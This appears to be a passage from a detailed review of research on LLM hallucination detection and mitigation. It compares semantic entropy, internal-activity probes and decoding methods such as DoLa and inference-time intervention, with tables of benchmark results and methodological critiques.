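Ten different cities would give 2.30, the highest possible score for ten samples. If the model answers Toronto all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = 0 because log 1 is 0. Ten correct answers of Ottawa would also give 0, because the score measures only how much the answers agree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia, the life sciences, Google searches and school maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Three alternatives scored between 0.69 and 0.70: entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, a probe, and asking the model whether its answer was true. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in all three model families. Its performance has also fallen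 less than that of many other detectors when researchers changed how they graded the answers.

The grouping step can separate answers that are compatible. In one example, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The system treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

### The same wrong answer every time

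Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that can change with the random sampling. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model has learned from bad training data and repeats consistently. Other writers have recommended the method more broadly. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 clinical review, describes it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The method would not catch a wrong dose that a model gave in every sample.

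Li and colleagues asked one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each SQuAD question ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. Repeated questioning probably misses a larger share than that, because ten answers that differ in wording but share one wrong meaning would also score 0, and nine matching wrong answers with one exception would score only 0.33.

Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 abstain on SimpleQA questions unless two answers agreed, roughly a third of the wrong answers remained. Sampling ten answers would probably have exposed some of these, since two guesses can match by chance.

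Semantic entropy also scored lower in Li and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. Across three small models and three sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, averaging 0.71. This is not a failed replication, because the models, sampling settings and grading all differed from the original 2024 tests. But when Yona and colleagues simulated a detector with an AUROC of 0.71, it had to discard about half of the correct answers.

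Li and colleagues tried to make wrong answers less uniform by training the models on several wordings of each correct answer. After this training, the models varied their wording on all questions, but their meaning varied mainly when they were wrong. The AUROC usually rose, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, from 0.732 to 0.839. But ordinary training on single correct answers raised it to 0.803, so only about a third of that gain came from the varied wordings.

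Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these repeated errors "stubborn hallucinations". They propose to detect them by adding a little noise to the model's numerical representation of the question. They hypothesise that the noise will disrupt a memorised error but not a fact learned from many contexts. The test uses the model's gradients, which show how its internal settings would have to change to alter the answer, so a customer who can see only the model's text could not run it.

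### Using a detector outside its test set

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold on questions with known answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such thresholds work on other questions, testing 19 detectors on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

For each detector, they chose a threshold that should catch a given share of hallucinations, such as 80%, and measured the gap between that target and the share it caught on new questions. They averaged this error over targets from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA when the threshold came from each of three sources. NaturalQA contains factual questions, like TriviaQA, while GSM8K contains maths problems.

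| | Threshold from TriviaQA | Threshold from NaturalQA | Threshold from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Eccentricity (similarity of sampled answers) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| MARS (weighted word probabilities) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Kernel language entropy (similarity of sampled answers) | 4.7 | 6.2 | 17.3 |
| P(True) (model judges its own answer) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
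| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| INSIDE (internal activity) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

Most detectors came close to their target when the threshold was set on the same kind of question, but many missed it by a wide margin when the threshold was set on maths problems. Bakman and colleagues found consistently low errors only for semantic entropy, eccentricity and MARS. Repeated sampling alone does not explain this stability, because MARS does not use it, while kernel language entropy does and was much less stable. The measure also covers only the hallucinations caught, so a threshold could hit its target and still flag too many correct answers.

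Everyday changes to the prompt had little effect on the detectors. When Bakman and colleagues put three earlier questions and answers before each new question, most detectors performed about as well as before. One or two typing errors also made little difference.

Telling the model to be confident lowered the detectors' performance more. Bakman and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction, and used an automated search to find a similar prompt for GPT-4o-mini. Performance dropped on several datasets, especially for detectors that use GPT-4o-mini's word probabilities. Detectors that compare sampled answers were affected less. The researchers treat the instruction as an attack, but a company might put similar words in its own chatbot's prompt to make it sound helpful.

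Combining detectors helped a little. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to fit a weighted formula to the scores of all 19 detectors. On a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), the formula scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the best single detector in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and matched it in the fourth. A plain average of the detectors' scores did well on TriviaQA but fell below the best single detector on GSM8K.

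### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole text is of little use. Having the model write the text again does not help much either, because the second version may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. The model then answered each question three times, and the system calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim.

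"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people. It detected false claims better overall than P(True), which asks GPT-4 whether a claim is true. But once the system had rejected the most suspect 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly better at choosing which of the rest to keep.

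Bakman and colleagues found that a similar procedure worked best for the detectors they adapted to long answers, and that using several questions per claim usually helped. The detectors still did noticeably worse on long answers than on short questions. They also did worse on a set covering 38 topics than on biographies, the usual test material.

Errors in long answers also build on one another. A model that wrongly places a scientist at Oxford may then invent her Oxford supervisor and thesis. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested semantic entropy on such sequences, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that directly followed it. The later claims scored 28% to 34% lower, so they looked less suspect. They were also nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858).

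Chakrabarti attributes the drop in uncertainty to the model taking its first error as given, which makes the words that follow easy to predict. This would be a serious weakness, because a detector might flag the invented post at Oxford and miss the false details built on it. However, the comparison covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, the detector could still tell them apart from false ones, so the drop does not show how many errors it would miss.

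## Can a model's internal activity show that it is wrong?

A model's internal activity often differs between true and false statements, and a probe can detect the difference. But a probe can also score well by recognising the type of task or the style of a benchmark's false answers. When researchers removed these clues, several published detectors did little better than guessing. Some newer probes have worked better on new material, but they still miss many errors.

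Unlike repeated sampling, probes need only one answer, and they could in principle detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the small model Llama-2-7B. Researchers build a probe from these numbers in four steps:

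1. They collect statements or answers and label each one true or false.
2. They run each one through the model and record the numbers at a chosen layer, often for the last token only.
3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the numbers.
4. They test the classifier on examples left out of the training and report its AUROC or accuracy.

The simplest classifier is linear. It calculates p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the recorded list of numbers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Fitting favors any pattern that separates the two groups, even if it is unrelated to truth. If most of the false examples are long, the probe can succeed by measuring length.

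### SAPLMA replicated, but did not generalise

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe that uses a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. They tested it on simple statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a random wrong detail, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth to show that it had not just memorised a topic.

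*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with the original statements. It is one of the few strict replications in this field, and it succeeded. With the best layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe's average accuracy was 83% in both studies. The original scores ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Prompting a model to label the statements itself gave only about 54% accuracy, so the probe found information that the model's answers did not reveal.

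Random swaps produce absurd claims such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would rarely write. Servedio and colleagues then made the test more realistic by replacing the random swaps with wrong details that the model rated as plausible, and the original probe's accuracy fell to 74%.

Probe accuracy fell much further on answers that the models had written. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained new probes on these answers, using GPT-4o mini as the judge model. For Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

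This is a hard test because every question comes with both right and wrong answers, so recognising difficult questions does not improve a probe's score. A probe that recognised only difficult questions could still be useful as a warning, but it would not show what the title of the 2023 paper suggests, that the model's activity registers which of its answers is wrong. Servedio and colleagues tested only two small, old models, and larger ones might do better.

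### What ReDeEP claimed

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for retrieval systems. The detector looks for answers that the supplied documents do not support, even though the documents are accurate and relevant. It calculates two scores from parts of the model whose roles researchers think they partly understand, instead of giving a classifier all the raw numbers.

The first part consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one being processed. For each token in the answer, ReDeEP finds the 10% of document tokens to which a head gives the most weight. The external context score, E, measures how closely the model's representation of those tokens matches its representation of the answer token. A low score suggests that the model is not using the documents or is losing the information it took from them.

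The second part consists of feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of what a model learned in training. ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score, P, measures how much such a layer changes the model's next-word predictions. A high score suggests that the layer is adding information learned in training.

The detector combines the scores for selected heads and layers, with α and β as positive weights:

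H = α ΣP − β ΣE

A higher H means the answer is more suspect. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC on RAGTruth of 0.73 when scoring answers token by token and 0.75 when scoring longer chunks, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA. They claimed a significant improvement over existing detectors and used the scores to steer the model towards its documents.

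### How pooling tasks can create a signal

RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering everyday questions from supplied passages, summarising news articles, and writing a description of a business from a structured record (data-to-text writing). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, against 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. The gap was wider in the test portion, where the rates were 82% for data-to-text and about a third for each of the other tasks.

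The researchers wrote a rule that ignores what the answer says and labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer free of hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.71, slightly above SAPLMA's and 0.02 to 0.03 below those of the two versions of ReDeEP.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes 100 business descriptions, 80 of which contain errors, and answers 100 questions, 20 of them wrongly. A detector gives every description a score of 1 and every answer a score of 0. Within either task all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now pool the tasks and draw one wrong output and one right output at random:

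- There is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the wrong one is a description and the right one an answer. The detector ranks this pair correctly.
- There is a 32% chance that both come from the same task. This is a tie, which counts as half.
- There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the wrong one is an answer and the right one a description. The detector ranks this pair incorrectly.

The pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the detector cannot tell a good description from a bad one.

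A detector that reads internal activity could easily use this shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain records in JSON, a computer format full of brackets and quotation marks, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activity picked out those prompts perfectly. That does not prove that ReDeEP relies on the format. Scores within each task are better evidence, because the shortcut cannot help there. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B from Dubanowska and colleagues. The last column is for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD.

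| | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All three pooled | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP (by token) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (a non-linear classifier) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The pooled score for ReDeEP almost exactly matches the one its developers published, so their result could be repeated, but most of it seems to come from pooling. The same pattern appeared with two other Llama models. Llama-2-13B had a pooled score of 0.82, but no task score above 0.67.

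The scores within tasks are low but mostly above 0.5, so internal activity may still contain some useful signal. The plain linear probe beat ReDeEP on all three tasks. Fewer than 30 test answers in the data-to-text writing task were free of hallucinations, so chance could have had a large effect on its score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

### Detectors on new material

On SQuAD, every detector in the table scored between 0.50 and 0.55. This was a demanding test because the labeling method changed along with the questions. People had marked the errors in RAGTruth, while a judge model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers. But the detectors also scored only 0.45 to 0.65 when the researchers trained them on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another.

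ReDeEP's settings did not always work on other datasets either. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another set of answers based on documents. It scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Among other checks, they recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

Adding a single word to a statement can make a probe fail. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the SAPLMA probe on negated sentences, and its accuracy fell to chance, according to a summary by Dubanowska and colleagues. The probe may have learned to detect something like "true and contains no negation". That property matches truth perfectly in a list of statements without negation, but not for "Paris is not the capital of Germany", which is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also tested SAPLMA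 on altered statements, and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

### Are near-perfect scores on HaluEval real?

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports surprisingly high AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval for linear probes on three small models.

In this test, the models read answers they had not written. HaluEval supplies a true and a false answer to each question, along with a background passage. The model reads the question, the passage and one answer, and the probe classifies the resulting activity. The true and false answers may differ in wording as well as in truth, and a probe can use both differences. The test was also small, with 400 answers per benchmark and a fifth of them held back for scoring.

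Aiersilan tested a much cruder measure, how widely the model spread its attention across the text in its first layer. This separated HaluEval's true and false answers with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But so early in the model, the signal may reflect little more than matching words. It disappeared or became much weaker on benchmarks without a passage.

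Other tests on HaluEval produced far lower scores. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained SAPLMA on HaluEval with three other small models and got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. Their own detector, which tracks how the activity changes from layer to layer, scored 0.76 to 0.84, and its score fell less than SAPLMA's when they moved it to another dataset. The models and procedures differed from Aiersilan's, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 0.997 is due to the supplied pairs.

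*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested the effect of supplied answers more directly, though on TruthfulQA. They subtracted the average activity for true answers from the average for false ones to get a direction along which the two groups differ. In a small trial with one Qwen model, they learned this direction from supplied pairs and applied it to answers the model had written. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

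Lee and colleagues compare this 0.48 with the 0.943 that a full probe achieved on the supplied pairs, which exaggerates the drop. The direction alone averaged 0.834 on supplied pairs in their main experiments, so the drop is smaller but still large. The direction for the model's own answers was almost unrelated to the one for supplied answers. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work, but this test suggests that supplied pairs can't replace those answers.

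Some evidence suggests that such probes detect more than style. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their three benchmarks, and that correcting for length barely changed their results. Pushing the model's activity in the "false" direction also made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences between the paired answers. The directions they found on different benchmarks were almost unrelated, which they attribute to different types of hallucination. Two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had nearly the same direction, which supports this view, but the false answers in both halves also share that benchmark's writing style.

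The 0.997 score therefore shows that a probe can separate the answers in HaluEval, but it is weak evidence that the same probe would catch a model's own mistakes. Aiersilan did not test the probes across datasets, and also cautions that results may differ when models write their own answers.

### Probes that carried over

The strongest evidence for probes comes from a study of models' own long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates, places and citations. They had models write detailed answers on many subjects. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each such detail and marked whether it found support. They trained a linear probe to score every token as the model writes, so that a system could flag an invented court case immediately.

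They also trained a stronger version that uses LoRA to make small adjustments to the model itself. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. They did not train the probes on HealthBench, which contains medical questions, or on MATH.

| | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
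| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes also worked on answers written by other models. One model processed another's answer, and its own probe scored the text. Across five models, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. The type of training data made a larger difference. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Training on long answers and testing on short ones reduced AUROC by less than 0.05.

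These results are evidence against the idea that probes always fail on new material. They do not overturn the Samsung finding, because Obeso and colleagues checked facts against the web, while RAGTruth tests whether an answer agrees with its documents. Pooling different kinds of entity may also have raised the overall scores. If models invent citations more often than place names, a probe can score higher by recognising citations. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the probe also did well on MATH, which has no such entities to recognise.

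The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The approach can also miss a false link between two real things, such as a scientist placed at the wrong university.

Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes ready for use in products. On long answers, the best ones detected about 70% of invented details and wrongly flagged 10% of accurate ones. When they used the probe to make a model abstain on SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

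*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) returned to RAGTruth and reported both pooled scores and scores for each task. A second model, the observer, reads the documents, question and finished answer, and a linear probe classifies the observer's internal activity. The method therefore works on answers from closed models, whose internal activity outsiders cannot see. The best probe scored 0.894 with all tasks pooled. It scored 0.880 on data-to-text writing, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summaries, so the average across tasks was 0.859. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect, a detector that uses only the text, raised the pooled score to 0.924 and the average to 0.901.

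Pooling thus added about 0.035 to the probe's score and 0.023 to the combined one. Its effect was far larger in the Samsung study, where the linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. Part of the difference may come from the design of the probes. The Samsung probe used only the last token, while Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the activity over the whole answer and found that using a single token lowered AUROC by at least 0.07. They also trained on 15,090 answers from six models. Answer length explained little of the result, since the pooled score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared answers of similar length.

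Their probe, however, tests something different from SAPLMA. The observer can compare the answer with the documents, so a high score does not show that the mistake was reflected in the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. In practice the probe resembles a verifier whose judgment is read from its internal activity instead of its words. Probing the observer worked better than asking it directly, which gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73 depending on the model, although the researchers tried only one prompt.

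The probe's score hardly depended on which model had written the answer, since leaving one of the six models out of training lowered it by at most about 0.02. But all six date from 2023. Without any training on HaluEval, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on its questions but only 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. They also gave many false alarms or missed errors when hallucinations were rare. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations, the best probe's F1 score (which penalises both kinds of mistake) was about 0.40 at the default threshold, against 0.76 overall. To use the probe on a current model, a developer would need labelled answers from that model to choose a new threshold.

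## Does changing how words are chosen make current models more truthful?

Changing how a model chooses its words raised truthfulness scores a lot on the models of 2023, but the same methods have helped some newer models and harmed others. Part of the improvement came from a change in how often the model gave a real answer, not from more accurate answers.

A probe only flags a suspect answer, whereas the methods in this section are meant to prevent the error by altering the model's calculations as it writes. They don't supply the model with documents, and they need little or no training. They assume that the model has learned the right answer but gives another one more weight, so they can't help with a fact it never learned.

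### Subtracting a weaker model's preferences

Contrastive decoding compares the predictions of two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model with a small one and scored each possible next word w:

score(w) = log p_large(w) − log p_small(w)

A word scores well if the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small model does. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often, so subtracting the small model's scores should leave what the large model does better. In one example, the large model tended to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" had by far the highest score.

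The subtraction can also promote nonsense. The large model gave the stray computer term "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. A plausibility filter solves this by keeping only words to which the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its top choice.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues claimed that the method made text more coherent, not more truthful. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tried it on reasoning and added a strength setting, β. Here s is the raw score that a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities:

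score(w) = (1 + β) s_large(w) − β s_small(w)

With β at 0.5, LLaMA-65B's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 56.8%, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. So there was already evidence in 2023 that the method could harm factual recall.

### Contrasting early and late layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, replaced the small model with an earlier layer of the same model. Researchers can convert the activity at any layer into next-word probabilities, as if the model stopped there. When the answer is the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability throughout, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability mainly in the later layers. DoLa rewards words that gain in this way:

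score(w) = log p_final(w) − log p_early(w)

For each new word, it uses the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It also applies the plausibility filter.

Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%, while the early layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 5%. Seattle scores log(50/50) = 0 and Olympia scores log(40/5) = 2.1. These scores convert to probabilities of 11% for Seattle and 89% for Olympia.

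### Steering the model's activity

Inference-time intervention acts earlier, before the model has calculated its next-word probabilities. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, built it in four steps:

1. They ran a model on TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers and recorded the activity of every attention head.
2. They trained a probe on each head and kept the heads whose probes best separated true from false (48 heads in the main setting).
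3. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activity for false answers from the average for true ones, which gave a "truthful" direction, v.
4. As the model wrote, they shifted the activity of these heads in that direction at every token.

For one head with activity h, the shift is:

h′ = h + aσv

Here σ is how much the activity normally varies along v, and a is the strength, which they set to 15. Like the direction Lee and colleagues tested, v comes from ready-made answers, so it may partly reflect how a benchmark's false answers are worded.

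### The original gains

Graders judge whether each TruthfulQA answer is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The main score is therefore the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | LLaMA-7B | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| DoLa | LLaMA-13B | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| DoLa | LLaMA-33B | 31.7% | 49.1% |
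| DoLa | LLaMA-65B | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The LLaMA models are base models, and Alpaca and Vicuna are early instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. All but Vicuna started with scores of about a quarter to a third, which left a lot of room to improve. Vicuna started higher but still gained 22.5 points.

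Li, Patel and colleagues found that a simple baseline beat the intervention on LLaMA-7B. Putting some TruthfulQA questions and answers into the prompt raised the score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 51.4% for both together. The intervention also helped less outside TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, it raised the score from 89.6% to 91.1%, in a test where the model only had to rate a true answer above a false one written by GPT-4.

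DoLa's multiple-choice results have held up. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, ran it on the same four LLaMA models as a baseline for their own method. All four improved on a TruthfulQA score that measures the share of probability given to the true options, though each gained less than in the original study. LLaMA-7B rose from 40.4% to 56.5%, compared with 40.6% to 63.8% originally. Two newer base models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, gained 10 and 8 points.

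This comes close to a successful replication, but the test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers. A gain therefore doesn't show that the model would write more truthful answers itself.

### A controlled test on newer models

Instruction-tuned models now score much higher before any method is applied. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found baseline TruthfulQA scores of 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study covered 15 methods and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval.

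Sun applied six controls:

- The learned methods trained on HaluEval, so they had not seen any TruthfulQA questions.
- Two judge models graded the answers, with several versions of the grading prompt.
- Every method had to compete with simple settings, such as allowing a little more chance in the choice of words.
- Separate comparisons covered answers of similar length and answers that were not refusals.
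- Confidence intervals showed how far each result might be due to chance.
- Repeated runs with three random seeds measured the noise, which was about 1.3 points either way.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely word | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| A little chance (temperature 0.3) | not given | not given | 61% |
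| DoLa (best of seven settings) | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| Inference-time intervention (best of three strengths) | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| TRACE-LD (learned adapter) | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Self-critique | 75% | 83% | 71% |

TRACE-LD is a small trained network that adjusts the scores of possible next words. It gained 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with TruthfulQA, but only 1.0 when it was trained on HaluEval. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the HaluEval-trained version lost 2.0 points, improving 72 answers and worsening 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The network changed about 15% of the words, and over half of those were function words such as "the" and "of", so it seems to have been disturbing the text in general more than correcting facts.

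Self-critique has the model review and rewrite its answer. Its gain shrank from 12.0 percentage points on 100 questions to 3.1 on all 817, but this was still the only statistically significant gain in the full test. Step-by-step prompting (Chain of Thought) did better on most benchmarks. The next table gives changes in percentage points.

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
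| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, step by step | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

The gains from step-by-step prompting do not come from longer answers. When Sun told Llama-3-8B to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75% with answers less than half their usual length. The gains from self-critique do not seem to come from the criticism either, since asking the model to rewrite its answer without criticising it worked just as well.

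### Problems with the controlled test

The evidence against the three older methods (DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention) is weaker than the study's size suggests, because the study tested them on only 100 questions, with one model. Sun concludes that no method of this kind significantly improved results on the full TruthfulQA benchmark, but the study ran only the adapter, the temperature setting and self-critique on all of it.

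A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. Sun calculates that the tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than 4.8 points, but says in one place that this limit applies to all 817 questions and in another that it applies to 200. With 100 questions, the limit would be roughly 12 points, judging by how much the adapter's results varied. Given DoLa's one-point loss, the method is therefore unlikely to repeat its original gains of 12 to 17 points, but a gain of a few points is still possible.

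Sun also rewrote inference-time intervention, and had to rewrite DoLa because its official code does not work with Llama 3. The study does not show that the rewritten versions reproduce the original gains on an older model, so errors in the new code could explain some of the poor results. Sun ran the intervention at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, compared with 15 in the original, though the two versions may use different scales.

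Contrastive decoding may have done better than the main table suggests, because that table uses only a single medium strength. In a separate test of different strengths, 66% of answers at the weakest setting were both truthful and informative, compared with 59% for the unmodified model and 61% for the temperature setting. This conflicts with the claim that no earlier method beat simple temperature tuning, unless the two tests used different questions.

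The figures on contaminated training data conflict too. According to the text, training the adapter on data with a 27% overlap with TruthfulQA produced the gain of 7.5 points. In a table, the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points, and the adapter did best with no overlap. Sun reads both results as signs of contamination, even though one is a gain and the other a loss. The fall from +7.5 to −2.0 is therefore a poor measure of how much contamination inflates results, especially because the number of questions also changed. The choice of judge had an even larger effect, moving the adapter's result from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 21.

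The gains from prompting also need a larger test. Self-critique produced a net gain of 25 good answers on 200 TruthfulQA questions (12.5 percentage points) and the same net gain of 25 on all 817 (about 3 points), where 68 answers improved and 43 got worse. If the grading was the same both times, there was no net gain on the other 617 questions. The 12-point gain for step-by-step prompting on Llama-3-8B seems to come from the same 200 questions, so it might also shrink on the full set.

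### DoLa on other newer models

Two other teams used DoLa as a baseline for their own methods and found both gains and losses. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three base models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the version in a standard software library on five models, most of them instruction-tuned. The table gives scores for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. The two teams calculated these scores slightly differently, so they can be reliably compared only within each row.

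| Tested by | Model | Before | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 28.1% | 41.8% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.9% | 51.8% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4% | 44.7% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 53.8% | 42.9% |
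| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | 56.1% | 48.4% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 62.9% |

DoLa helped every model that started below 45% and harmed every model that started above 50%. This fits Sun's explanation that newer models have less to gain, but there are only eight results, and the starting score depends heavily on the prompt and the grader. For example, Llama-3.1-8B started at 28% in one study and 44% in the other.

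The three largest gains came mostly from more informative answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of informative answers rose by about 21 points and the share of truthful ones by about 5. Outside TruthfulQA, the effects were small. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, DoLa changed the accuracy of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GLM on two reasoning benchmarks by between −3.1 and +1.4 points. It changed the share of correct facts in the models' long answers by less than one point.

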